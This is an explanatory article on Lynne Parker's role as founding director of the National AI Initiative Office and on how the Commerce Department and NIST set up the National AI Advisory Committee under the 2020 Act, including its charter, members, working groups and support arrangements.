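# Lynne Parker and the establishment of the National AI Advisory Committee

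## Who is Lynne Parker, and what did the 2020 Act create?

Lynne Parker is an American computer scientist who in January 2021 became the founding director of the National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office), a White House office that coordinates federal work on artificial intelligence. Earlier that month, Congress had required the creation of the office in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act). The Act also required the creation of the National AI Advisory Committee (the advisory committee, or NAIAC), a panel mainly of outside experts that advises the President and the Initiative Office. Parker was running the office when the Commerce Department set up the committee in 2021 and 2022, but the Act did not give her the job of founding it.

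### Parker's career to August 2022

Parker spent most of her research career on getting robots to work in teams. Her 1994 doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented ALLIANCE, software that lets several robots cooperate on a mission without a central controller. She tested it on three small wheeled rovers borrowed from the robot maker iRobot, the Associated Press reported in a 2021 profile. Her dissertation was the first anywhere on multi-robot systems, according to *Lynne Parker Biography* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that now administers the advisory committee. Parker began her career at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and in 2002 joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, where she rose to interim dean of engineering.

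Parker entered government in 2015 as head of the division of information and intelligent systems at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large share of American academic research. Under President Obama, she co-led work on the first federal strategic plan for AI research and development, published in 2016, and she later helped with the 2019 update, Federal News Network reported. Congress later required regular updates to such a plan.

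Parker moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science and technology, in August 2018 (Reilly, 2021, *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation*). She started as assistant director for AI and became deputy US chief technology officer in November 2019. She kept the deputy's title when she took over the Initiative Office, and she still signed with both titles in *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Parker, 2022). She was on loan from her university throughout. An OSTP spokesperson said in FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker* that she had served all four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and other outside employers.

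Parker was appointed director under President Trump. ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a post by a computing society's AI interest group, reported the appointment on 16 January, four days before Joe Biden took office. Parker stayed on under Biden, and the Associated Press described one of her first tasks as adapting to the new administration's priorities, which included the social risks of AI and its uses in health and climate work.

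Parker left OSTP in August 2022 to return to Knoxville. FedScoop quoted her as counting six years of federal service: two at the NSF (2015–2016) and four at OSTP. Federal News Network reported seven, and Tennessee Tech's *Alumni Q&A* (2023) lists her at the NSF until 2017, so it is uncertain when she left the NSF. She returned to OSTP in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*.

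### Coordination before the Act

The federal government was already coordinating its AI research when Congress passed the 2020 Act. In 2018 the White House created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence inside the National Science and Technology Council, the Cabinet-level body through which the President coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Under its charter, the Select Committee was to help agencies plan AI research together, advise on priorities, and look for ways to open federal data and computing power to researchers outside government. Its members included the heads of the NSF and of the defense and intelligence research agencies, under secretaries from Commerce, Defense and Energy, and representatives of the National Security Council and the White House budget office. OSTP, the NSF and the defense research agency DARPA co-chaired the committee.

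The Select Committee first met in June 2018, two months before Parker reached OSTP. At its second meeting, on 30 November, members reviewed public comments on the 2016 research plan and discussed how to track whether agencies were carrying it out, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018). Parker's slide presentation from late spring 2019, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, shows a subcommittee under the Select Committee and a working group under that. The subcommittee consisted of officials who controlled AI research budgets and did the Select Committee's operational work, and the working group consisted of AI experts from across the agencies.

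In February 2019 Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with the Select Committee as its coordinator. The initiative had six objectives, including sustained research investment, better access to federal data, worker training, and protection of the American lead against foreign rivals. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority, and NIST had 180 days to produce a plan for federal involvement in technical standards. But any President could revoke the order, and carrying it out depended on the money Congress appropriated.

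When OSTP opened the Initiative Office in January 2021, the White House presented the Act as largely codifying this earlier work. It announced that it was expanding the Select Committee and making it permanent, to serve as the senior interagency body the Act called for. The Act also gave a statutory basis to the research plan updates and the annual tally of federal AI research spending, both of which the administration had started in 2019. The outgoing administration had good reason to describe the law this way, but the description seems fair for the Act's interagency provisions.

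It left out the advisory committee, which the Act added. The 2018 charter had allowed the Select Committee to take "ad hoc advice" from private-sector groups, within the limits of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on how outside panels advise the government. It had not provided for a standing panel.

### What the Act created

The Act directs the President to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative (the Initiative), a federal programme of research, training and coordination. This is a separate thing in law from Trump's American AI Initiative, despite the similar name and a good deal of shared content. Congress gave it four purposes, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) sets out:

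1. to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development;
2. to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, in government and in the private sector;
3. to prepare the present and future workforce for AI across the economy and society;
4. to coordinate AI research, development and demonstration among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so that "each informs the work of the others".

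Congress limited the fourth purpose. Nobody acting under the Initiative may direct, approve or interfere with an intelligence activity, or change the classification of intelligence information, and the Initiative may not affect intelligence sources and methods. This leaves the intelligence agencies considerable say over how much they share. The Initiative ends on 1 January 2031.

Much of the Act concerns research. It provides for a network of AI research institutes and for research programmes at the NSF and the Energy Department. It also set up a task force, which Parker later co-led with the NSF, to plan a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. The Act required NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023. Congress relied on three bodies to run and review the Initiative.

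OSTP's director sets up the Initiative Office and appoints its head. The head's duties are to support the other two bodies, act as the federal point of contact on AI for agencies, companies, universities and states, carry out public outreach, and spread the Initiative's results across the government. None of these duties allows the head to give another agency an order or move its money, so the Associated Press overstated the role when it called Parker "America's first AI czar".

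The interagency committee of federal officials handles planning and budgets. The director of OSTP co-chairs it with a representative of the Commerce Department, the NSF or the Energy Department, who changes every year. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan for AI, with goals, priorities and metrics, and must update it at least every three years. Each year it also proposes a joint budget for the Initiative to the Office of Management and Budget and reports to Congress on spending. The Select Committee took on this role in January 2021. ACM SIGAI reported that the committee would also oversee the Initiative Office, so Parker's office answered to the committee it served.

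The advisory committee works from outside this structure. Its members come from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories, and they advise the President and the Initiative Office on the state of AI and on how well the Initiative is doing. Part of their job is to judge the Initiative against the metrics in the strategic plan that the interagency committee writes. In principle, their assessment then informs the next version of the plan.

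The Act gives the advisory committee's recommendations little force. The interagency committee must "take into consideration" the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them or explain why it has set one aside. The same clause tells it to consider existing reports and the views of academic, state, industry and other groups, and does not rank the advisory committee's advice above these. The Act does not place even this duty on the President or the Initiative Office, the two recipients of the advice. However, the advisory committee must send its reports to committees in both houses of Congress as well as to the President, and legislators can then ask the agencies what they did with the recommendations.

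### Who ordered the advisory committee

Two 2019 bills, one in each chamber of Congress, had already proposed a national coordination office and an external advisory committee, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act*. HFES's *Policy Update* noted that Representative Daniel Lipinski, who introduced the House bill, modelled it on the earlier National Quantum Initiative Act.

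The Act derives directly from H.R. 6216, which the chairwoman of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced in March 2020. The committee's one-page summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, gives the reasoning behind the three bodies. The interagency committee and the coordination office would formalize existing cooperation between agencies. The advisory committee would inform the strategic plan, follow the state of the science and make sure that the Initiative was meeting its goals, though it eventually got only the power to advise.

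The bill became law as part of the annual defense authorization bill, to which Representative Kendra Horn offered a version of it as an amendment, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020). CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020) reported that the Senate's defense bill had no equivalent and that it was unclear whether the provisions would survive negotiations between the chambers. They did, but Trump vetoed the entire defense bill. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 on 28 December 2020, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021). Later that month, Trump's White House cited the Act as proof of bipartisan support for its AI policy.

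No source documents Parker helping to draft the 2020 Act. In *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial*, a House Science Committee press release on H.R. 6216, Lucas mentioned input from "stakeholders and federal agencies" and Johnson thanked the stakeholders who had advised them, but neither named Parker. She was deputy US chief technology officer at the time and had a background in AI, so it would be unsurprising if someone had asked for her views, but this is a guess based on her job. In *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, Parker (2023) attributed the origin of the Initiative Office to "Congressional action".

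The 2020 Act directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish the advisory committee and appoint its members after consulting the director of OSTP, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General, and the Director of National Intelligence. The Act did not require consultation with the director of the Initiative Office.

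## How was the committee set up, and what did Parker's office do?

The Commerce Department took 16 months to set up the committee the Act required. The Act became law on 1 January 2021. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the committee and opened nominations on 8 September 2021, the department named the first 27 members on 14 April 2022, and they first met on 4 May 2022. Parker directed the Initiative Office throughout. Her office helped Commerce recruit the members, but NIST did almost all of the documented work to run the committee.

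### From the Act to the first appointments

On 8 September 2021 the Department of Commerce announced that it had established the committee. The Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), published the same day, stated only that the Secretary "shall establish" it. The notice was more accurate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the Act requires every advisory committee to submit a charter before it formally exists, and a Commerce official did not sign this committee's charter until 13 September.

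The filing date on that document, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, is blank. Commerce probably filed it on the day it was signed or soon after, because the charter was to lapse three years after filing and the department filed its replacement on 13 September 2024. The Act exempts the committee from the rule that ends most advisory committees after two years unless someone renews them, so the committee continues indefinitely, but its charter needs periodic renewal.

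Some accounts date the committee to April 2022, when Commerce appointed its members. Its chair, Miriam Vogel, said at a Brookings Institution event a year later that it was "formed officially last April" (transcript in Brookings' *The Future of AI*, 2023), and the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *NIST Zeroes In on AI* that it "was convened" that month. But the members did not meet until 4 May, according to Vogel's remarks and to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting*.

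This timetable made the Act's first deadline impossible to meet. According to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the committee had to send its first report to the President and Congress within a year of 1 January 2021. Nominations closed on 25 October 2021, which left less than ten weeks to choose the members, convene them and write the report. The charter still repeated the deadline, which passed three months before the committee had any members. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) described the report as due "after the first year", which obscures the delay because the Act counted from its own enactment, not from the committee's first meeting. The report appeared in May 2023, about 16 months late.

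Axios also called the appointments the Biden administration's first substantive step on AI policy, though Congress had ordered them before Biden took office.

### Choosing the members

The Act did not specify the number of members. The 2021 charter set a minimum of nine, and the 2024 charter added a maximum of 35. The Act named civil rights and disability rights organizations among the civil society groups to be represented. In choosing members, the Secretary had to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, scientists, and the defense and law enforcement communities, among others. Members serve three-year terms without pay and may serve two terms in a row.

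Candidates sent their papers to two NIST officials. More than 65 submissions arrived in just over a week, NIST's public affairs director, Jennifer Huergo, said in Nextgov's *Nominations for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Are Flowing In* (2021). She said NIST would manage the process and submit candidates to the Secretary, who would make the appointments.

Parker's office had some part in the selection, but it is hard to tell how large. The September announcement described Commerce as recruiting candidates while "working with" the Initiative Office. In November 2021, after Parker had spoken at a *Fortune* conference on AI, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers reported that her office was reviewing the nominations (ASME's *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*). That single sentence in a professional society's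 news item is the most specific evidence of the office's role. It is compatible with Huergo's account, since NIST could have collected the papers and then asked Parker's office for its views. The Secretary also had to consult the director of OSTP, and the Initiative Office would have been the natural part of OSTP to do that work. But neither the announcement nor the news item shows whether Parker read any applications herself or argued for or against any candidate.

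FedScoop's *Commerce establishes National AI Advisory Committee* went further, reporting that Commerce and the Initiative Office "formed" the committee together. This overstates the office's part, because the Act gave the Secretary the power to form the committee, and Commerce credited the office only with helping to recruit.

The Department of Commerce named 27 members on 14 April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. Seven came from universities. The other eight came from nonprofit groups, policy institutes, the software industry's trade association and the AFL-CIO, the largest American labour federation. None came from a federal laboratory, although the Act called for such members and Commerce had promised them in September.

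Vogel, the chair, ran EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI. The vice chair, James Manyika, was at Google. The Secretary chose both. The charter distinguishes between members appointed for their own expertise, who count as special government employees, and "representatives", who speak for an interest group. Vogel told the Brookings audience that all of the members served in their individual capacity. Formally, Manyika was therefore not there to speak for Google, though this may not reassure everyone, because so many members came from companies that build or sell AI.

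### What Congress asked the committee to advise on

The Act lists 13 topics, and the charter copies them almost word for word. Eight are mainly about AI and its effects:

- American competitiveness, including how US research investment compares with that of other countries;
- the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", a term for AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work;
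- the workforce, from the jobs that AI might displace to training for people who face barriers to employment;
- ethical, legal, safety and security issues, and whether the Initiative deals with them adequately;
- legal accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law, and how to protect individual rights without holding back innovation;
- cooperation with allies on research, technical standards and compatible regulation;
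- the use of the Initiative's resources to improve government operations such as health care and disaster recovery;
- opportunities for different parts of the country, including rural and Tribal communities.

The remaining five are about how the government runs the Initiative. The committee is to measure progress against the strategic plan's metrics and advise on whether the plan is helping to keep the United States in the lead, on the balance of activities and funding, on management and coordination, and on whether the Initiative needs updating. These duties related most directly to Parker's work, since her office's main job was coordination.

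Parker and Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF presented a slide on the committee in *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (Parker and Gianchandani, 2021), a presentation mostly about the planned national pool of computing power for researchers. The slide lists all 13 topics in shortened form. It reduces the second to "State of AI science", without the reference to artificial general intelligence. This omission probably means little, since most of the other topics lost their details too.

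### The meeting of 4 May 2022

The first meeting ran from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. at the Commerce Department in Washington. Members could attend in person or online, and the public could watch a webcast. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the speakers were Raimondo, her deputy Don Graves, Locascio, acting OSTP director Alondra Nelson, and Parker. Locascio introduced the members. Graves hoped that their recommendations would help the country move toward responsible AI that advances economic equity.

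Raimondo told members that the stakes were too high for them simply to attend meetings and that Commerce needed their "time and effort", MeriTalk reported. She asked them for strategies to speed up useful innovation, regulate AI, and help the United States lead, with its allies, in the bodies that set technical standards. The request was ambitious because the members were unpaid advisers with no regulatory power.

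Vogel announced five working groups, and each member was to join two:

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Leadership in trustworthy AI | Victoria Espinel, BSA (the software trade association) |
| Leadership in research and development | Ayanna Howard, Ohio State University, and Ashley Llorens, Microsoft |
| The US workforce and opportunity | Trooper Sanders, Benefits Data Trust |
| US leadership in competitiveness | Yll Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project |
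| International cooperation | Zoë Baird, Markle Foundation |

No group's stated subject was the running of the Initiative. The Federal Register (2022) notice of the meeting described how members would organize themselves to cover the eight topics about AI and its effects, but it listed none of the five about the Initiative's own progress, plan, funding and management. The committee did not ignore these questions altogether. Vogel later linked the competitiveness group to the Act's references to the Initiative Office and to "alignment across the executive branch", so that group seems to have covered coordination. Still, reviewing the work of Parker's office was not prominent in the committee's first plans.

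More than 40 people sent in questions beforehand, and NIST published them in *Public Questions and Comments Received During Online Registration* (2022). Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project asked what success would look like for the committee. Jonathon Smereka, a technical expert at a US Army research centre, asked how it would do more than "suggest more research happen". The agenda set aside about 15 minutes for all the questions. Commerce reported that Vogel and Manyika addressed the public's comments, but its account does not include their answers.

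Parker's remarks at the launch, including anything she said about her office's plans for working with the members, are not on the accessible public record either. Commerce named her as a speaker without quoting her, and MeriTalk quoted only Vogel and Raimondo. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires detailed minutes of every meeting and public access to a committee's papers. In October 2022 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, complained that the committee had not posted its meeting records. CAIDP's page *National AI Advisory Committee (US)* now lists minutes and a video for 4 May, but NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (January 2025), contains no minutes or agendas, which readers have to request by email.

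### The law-enforcement subcommittee

The Act also required the committee's chair to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. Its subjects were bias, including the authorities' use of facial recognition; data security; how government could adopt AI for policing and security while limiting abuse; and legal standards on privacy, civil rights and disability rights.

Under the Act, the subcommittee "shall provide advice to the President", but the charter added "through the Committee". The charter bars the subcommittee from giving advice or work products directly to the President, the Initiative Office, the Secretary or NIST. The full committee must debate and adopt any recommendation, such as one to restrict facial recognition, before it goes out. The 2024 charter kept this rule.

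Commerce invited nominations for the subcommittee in September 2021, and Vogel formally established it at the May 2022 meeting, but it had no members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy pressed the committee about the delay that October. In April 2023, Vogel said the Secretary had approved the members. Because of the delay, NAIAC (2023), the committee's first-year report, left out AI in criminal justice. By then Parker had been gone from the Initiative Office for about eight months, so the subcommittee never functioned during her time there.

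### Who supported the committee

As director of the Initiative Office, Parker was formally responsible for supporting the committee. The U.S. Code requires the director to provide "technical and administrative support".

Commerce announced on 8 September 2021 that NIST would provide administrative support, and the charter signed five days later assigned support to NIST alone, through the agency's Information Technology Laboratory and its director's office. NIST expected to spend about $300,000 a year on travel, meetings and contractors, plus the time of one and a half full-time staff. NIST's director appoints the designated federal officer, a government employee whom every advisory committee must have. This officer calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves the agenda, attends, and can adjourn the meeting in the public interest. The charter gives Parker's office no such tasks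 and mentions it almost entirely as a recipient of advice.

The current charter, filed in September 2024 under the same title, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, has the same division of work and a larger budget:

| | 2021 charter | 2024 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides support | NIST | NIST |
| Estimated operating cost per year | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Estimated staff (full-time equivalent) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
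| Number of members | at least 9 | 9 to 35 |
| Life of the charter | 3 years | 4 years |

So it would be wrong to suppose that Parker's office ran the committee at first and that NIST took over after she left.

The evidence suggests that NIST, not the Initiative Office, also arranged the committee's technical support. In July 2022, while Parker was still in office, NIST announced that it would hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, without competition, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The institute was to do research for the committee, prepare fact sheets, attend meetings and draft the committee's reports for its approval. The Center objected that NIST had not justified hiring a contractor to write what should have been the members' own report. Intelligence Community News' *NIST seeks AI committee support* reported that NIST had sought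 a contractor for much the same work in a notice dated 26 August. In the notice, NIST stated that Congress had directed it to support the committee. Congress may have done so elsewhere, but the Act's sections on the committee and the Initiative Office give that duty to the office's director.

None of the founding documents explains how the Act's instruction to Parker fits with the charter's assignment to NIST. The simplest explanation is that NIST already had staff who knew how to run such committees. Huergo pointed out that NIST did the same work for a federal board on information security and privacy. Parker's office, by contrast, was only months old when Commerce drew up the charter. Parker may well have agreed to the arrangement, or even asked for it, but this is a guess.

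Few tasks can be traced to Parker's office. It helped to recruit members and was reportedly reviewing nominations in November 2021. Parker spoke at the launch, and the committee's first-year report lists her among the experts thanked for sharing their insights. In the same report, the committee thanked NIST as the body responsible for administering it. Parker's office may also have helped with the committee's web page, which was on ai.gov, the government site that hosted the pages of the computing task force she co-led. The 2021 slides describe the Initiative Office as a "central hub" for federal coordination and mention its outreach, but not its duty to support the two committees. This also suggests a limited role, although the slides are only a summary and the omission does not prove that the office neglected that duty.

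The Act put the Initiative Office in an awkward position, because the office was to support and take advice from a committee that would review the office's own management and coordination. If Parker's staff had prepared the agendas and drafted the reports, they would have been helping to assess their own work. NIST's role reduced this problem, though NIST also had a stake in the reviews, since the Act had given it AI programmes of its own. The conflict was probably strongest in the selection of members. If Parker's office did review the nominations, it had a say in who would judge its work, although Raimondo made the final choice.

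## How does the committee relate to Parker's view of coordination?

While in office, Parker described coordination as a small White House office with few powers bringing together agencies, companies, universities and allies. An outside advisory panel fits that approach, but she said very little about the committee in public. Her one known remark on it, from November 2021, seems to confuse it with another body. Any closer link between her views and the committee is inferred from the Act and the position she held.

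Parker's statements until August 2022 may also not fully reflect her own views, because she spoke as an official, first for Trump's White House and then for Biden's. But her Senate testimony of 16 May 2023 carries a note that the opinions are hers alone.

### A hub for research

Parker's 2019 slides give most space to research, which the Select Committee and the groups under it coordinated. In an executive order, President Trump told NASA, the NSF and the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Health departments to give AI projects priority when they allocated supercomputer time. He also told agencies to open more of their data to AI researchers.

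Other work followed a similar pattern. NIST led on technical standards and consulted companies and the public. The Select Committee's role in workforce policy was to provide expertise to a presidential council on workers and recommendations to a committee on science education. The slides' example of work with allies is the nonbinding AI principles that 42 countries had just approved through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

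The slides also mention outside advice. According to one slide, a one-day White House summit in May 2018, three months before Parker joined OSTP, set directions that later appeared in the executive order. More than 100 officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders attended. Another slide describes a partnership in which the government, companies and universities invest. Neither slide mentions civil society groups, which the Act later required the advisory committee to include.

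By September 2021 Parker was running the office that her slides with Gianchandani called the "central hub". Parker and Gianchandani also described it as charged with "overseeing and implementing" the Initiative, which is stronger language than the Act's list of duties supports. The office could not give orders, and even its money depended on cooperation. Under the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, OSTP's director sends Congress a yearly estimate of the office's costs and an agreed summary of what each agency will contribute. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot who had worked in the same MIT laboratory as Parker, fairly described the job when she told the Associated Press that Parker had chosen "to try to herd a lot of cats together".

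### Regulation under two presidents

In January 2020 the White House proposed principles for agencies that regulate companies' use of AI. Parker, then deputy chief technology officer, said officials had wanted to avoid "top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations", according to Inquirer Technology's *White House proposes guidelines for regulating the use of AI*. She told reporters that the principles were broad so that each agency could write rules suited to its own sector, MIT Technology Review reported. But agencies would have to explain to OSTP how any proposed AI rule satisfied the principles. So Parker objected to uniform rules for companies, but the same policy gave the White House a fairly strong check on the agencies, stronger than any the Act later gave the Initiative Office.

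In 2021 Parker sounded more open to regulation. The Associated Press reported that she was looking closely at Europe's efforts to limit risky uses of AI. At the *Fortune* conference that November, she said that a patchwork of rules did not help innovation, but that the right regulation could encourage it because people will not use technology they do not trust. She called the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a "very good comprehensive approach" that the United States should consider. According to the headline on Reilly's article, she said the country "should model" Europe's approach, but her quoted words do not go that far.

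Parker's position did change, but it is easy to exaggerate by how much. Her 2019 slides already called for regulation that protected privacy and civil liberties while supporting innovation. In 2021 she still wanted requirements to vary with risk, and suggested that a system that threatened nobody's life or civil rights might not need to explain its decisions in detail. She seems to have changed her position on whether regulators should each take their own approach. But she was speaking for a different President by then, so it is hard to tell how much of this was a change of mind.

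Ryan Calo, who co-directed the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, told the Associated Press that Biden's new AI.gov website presented AI as "a global project, improving humanity", whereas the Trump administration had treated it as a race to win. Calo imagined that Parker fitted better with Biden's team because she believed in expertise. According to the same article, some people who had worked with her were unsure how much of a shift the new administration was for her.

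Parker's own slides allow a partial check, because she used a similar diagram of priorities under both presidents:

| 2019, under Trump | 2021, under Biden |
|---|---|
| Prioritize AI research and development | Prioritize AI research and development |
| Remove barriers to innovation | Advance trustworthy AI |
| Ensure an AI-ready workforce | Train an AI-ready workforce |
| Lead international AI deliberations | Promote international AI engagement |
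| Leverage AI for government services | Leverage AI for government and national security |
| Defend national security | (merged with the item above) |
| (no separate heading) | Strengthen AI research infrastructure |

Both diagrams have American leadership in AI at the centre. The biggest change is in regulation, where modernizing governance came under removing barriers in 2019 and under trustworthy AI in 2021. This supports Calo's point about tone, but most of the programme carried over. Some of the new language also predated Biden, since Congress had made trustworthy AI one of the Initiative's purposes while Trump was still in office.

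Parker stressed this continuity herself. At the *Fortune* conference, she said that most AI legislation passed with support from both parties in both chambers. She thought some politicians worried more about harm and others about lost innovation, but people across the political spectrum recognized the need to balance the two. She had reason to say so, having just served both parties, but the Act's bipartisan origins support her claim. She later worked for a third administration as OSTP's principal deputy director, according to ETEC's short biography, *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D* (2025).

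### The research resource as her main example

The project Parker returned to most often was the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of computing power and data. She told Federal News Network in August 2022 that too much AI research was open only to people at large technology companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories. She wanted to "democratize" access so that more of the country's talent could contribute.

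The task force that planned the resource had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. The law let the co-chairs, Parker and Gianchandani, choose the members. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud served with officials from NIST and the Energy Department. Their plan had to recommend an agency to run the resource and ways to govern and fund it. It also had to address security, privacy, civil rights and the obstacles to releasing government data.

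The task force also sought advice from outside its membership. The law required it to consult many bodies, from the Defense Department to civil and disability rights organizations. In July 2021 OSTP and the NSF asked the public how to build the resource, and they later extended the deadline by a month. They received more than 80 responses, which the co-chairs said at the October meeting were on AI.gov, according to the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2021).

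In June 2022, a month after the advisory committee first met, Parker was still promoting the project at an event covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *National Initiative Aims to Democratize AI Research Access*. The task force published its final report in January 2023, five months after she left OSTP. In her Senate testimony in May 2023, she asked Congress to authorize and fund the resource, since the task force could only recommend it.

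Like the task force, the advisory committee can only make recommendations. Parker helped lead the task force, where officials and outside experts wrote one plan together, on one question and to a deadline. But the advisory committee had a much wider remit and no end date, and it advised her office from outside. The task force was closer to the working partnership between government, industry and universities that she had described since 2019.

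### A body that can direct agencies

In her August 2022 farewell interview with Federal News Network, Parker said that agencies had built up their "capacity and prioritization of AI" and were acting on the more than 20 AI strategies and related documents then listed on AI.gov. Nine months later she told senators that the country was "suffering right now from a lack of leadership and prioritization" on AI, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker proposes council to oversee and coordinate govt use of AI*. Her assessment may have changed partly because she no longer had to defend an administration's record. She was also asking Congress for new laws, which gave her a reason to stress the problem.

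A centre at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, purchasing and technology services to other agencies, helped them adopt AI. But Parker noted in her written testimony that neither this centre nor the Initiative Office was responsible for leading agencies in their own use and governance of AI. The White House budget office was supposed to write guidance on this, and she argued that the lack of guidance was slowing responsible adoption.

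Parker wanted Congress to act at two levels. Each agency would hire a chief AI officer with a budget, and would publish and regularly update an AI strategy. In December 2020, Trump had already ordered agencies to name a responsible official, but only some had appointed chief AI officers by the time of the hearing, according to Nextgov's *Tech experts say federal government needs more AI leadership positions at agencies* (2023). Across the government, a Chief AI Officers Council would write and update guidance, help agencies apply it and oversee their yearly lists of AI uses.

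The budget office and the Initiative Office would lead the council together. Parker chose the budget office because it already oversees agencies' performance, purchasing, finances and information technology. She wanted her old office, the Initiative Office, to contribute subject expertise, contacts across the agencies and an "ability to convene external stakeholders". The Initiative Office would remain a hub, but it would share leadership with an office that agencies have to listen to.

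Her support for NIST's framework for managing AI risks similarly combines flexibility with compulsion. The framework is voluntary, and organizations can adapt it to their own uses of AI. Parker asked Congress to make it compulsory for federal agencies when they design, buy or use AI, but not for companies, which she hoped would follow the government's example. Twenty departments and agencies had by then listed their AI uses, and those she cited ranged from customer-service chatbots to predicting the paths of hurricanes. The framework would give every agency a standard way to assess risk, with extra oversight for riskier uses rather than the same safeguards for every system. This is compatible with her 2020 objection to blanket rules.

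She also urged agencies to recruit experts through the exchange programme that had brought her to OSTP, MeriTalk reported.

One weakness of the plan was that the Initiative Office had no director. The post had been vacant since Parker left, and when Senator Maggie Hassan asked about it, Parker replied that filling it was imperative, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government’s role* (2023). The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, told FedScoop that he was open to Parker's ideas but did not want to rush. On 13 July he introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* (2023). Parker's testimony may have contributed to the bill, but the timing alone does not prove it.

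### What Parker said about the committee

Parker's one known remark on the advisory committee comes from the *Fortune* conference. Reilly reported her as saying that her office was forming a committee of academics and business people "to make sure that we democratize access" to computing infrastructure and data for AI research. Democratizing access was the purpose of the research resource and is not among the advisory committee's 13 topics. But the task force had already been meeting for months, so she must have been referring to the advisory committee, whose nominations her office was reviewing, as ASME reported. Either Parker conflated the two bodies or Reilly combined separate comments. The remark suggests that she considered forming the committee part of her office's work, but it is not reliable evidence of what she wanted from the members.

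Elsewhere, Parker said little or nothing about the committee. Her September 2021 slides list its topics without comment. When the Department of Commerce announced the committee that month, the White House's quote came from OSTP's director, Eric Lander, who said he looked forward to "learning from" the members. Parker's comments in the Federal News Network interview do not mention the committee, and in her farewell interview with FedScoop she discussed the risk framework and the research resource instead.

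The omission is most noticeable in her Senate testimony. The committee had discussed its draft first-year report in public on 25 April 2023, three weeks before the hearing, as speakers at the Brookings event noted. Parker praised her old office's ability to gather views from experts outside government but did not name the committee, which Congress had created to advise that office. This does not necessarily mean that she thought little of the committee, since the hearing was about agencies' own use of AI, a small part of the committee's charge.

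The committee probably suited Parker's idea of a hub. It gave the Initiative Office regular access to people from industry, universities and civil society, and she had favoured working with industry and universities since at least 2019. It was less suited to the problem she described in 2023. Vogel told the Brookings audience that the committee read its mandate strictly, as advice to the President and the White House. A President can order agencies to act on such advice, but the Initiative Office cannot. If Congress had made the office co-leader of a Chief AI Officers Council, the committee's recommendations would have reached the people who write the rules for agencies more directly. There is no record of Parker making that argument.

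## What did the committee say about coordination, and what became of it?

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) told President Biden that Parker's old office had no director and too few staff, and that the White House needed a stronger way to coordinate federal work on AI. The office had a director again by October 2023, and agencies appointed chief AI officers. The committee still exists in law but has shown little public sign of activity since early 2025. By late 2026 the White House was using a new task force for coordination and a different panel for outside advice.

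### The Year 1 report

The committee discussed a draft of its first report in April 2023, and NIST announced the final version on 22 June in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The report contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, and international cooperation. The fifth working group, on competitiveness, had no theme of its own. The committee put its recommendations on coordination under trustworthy AI.

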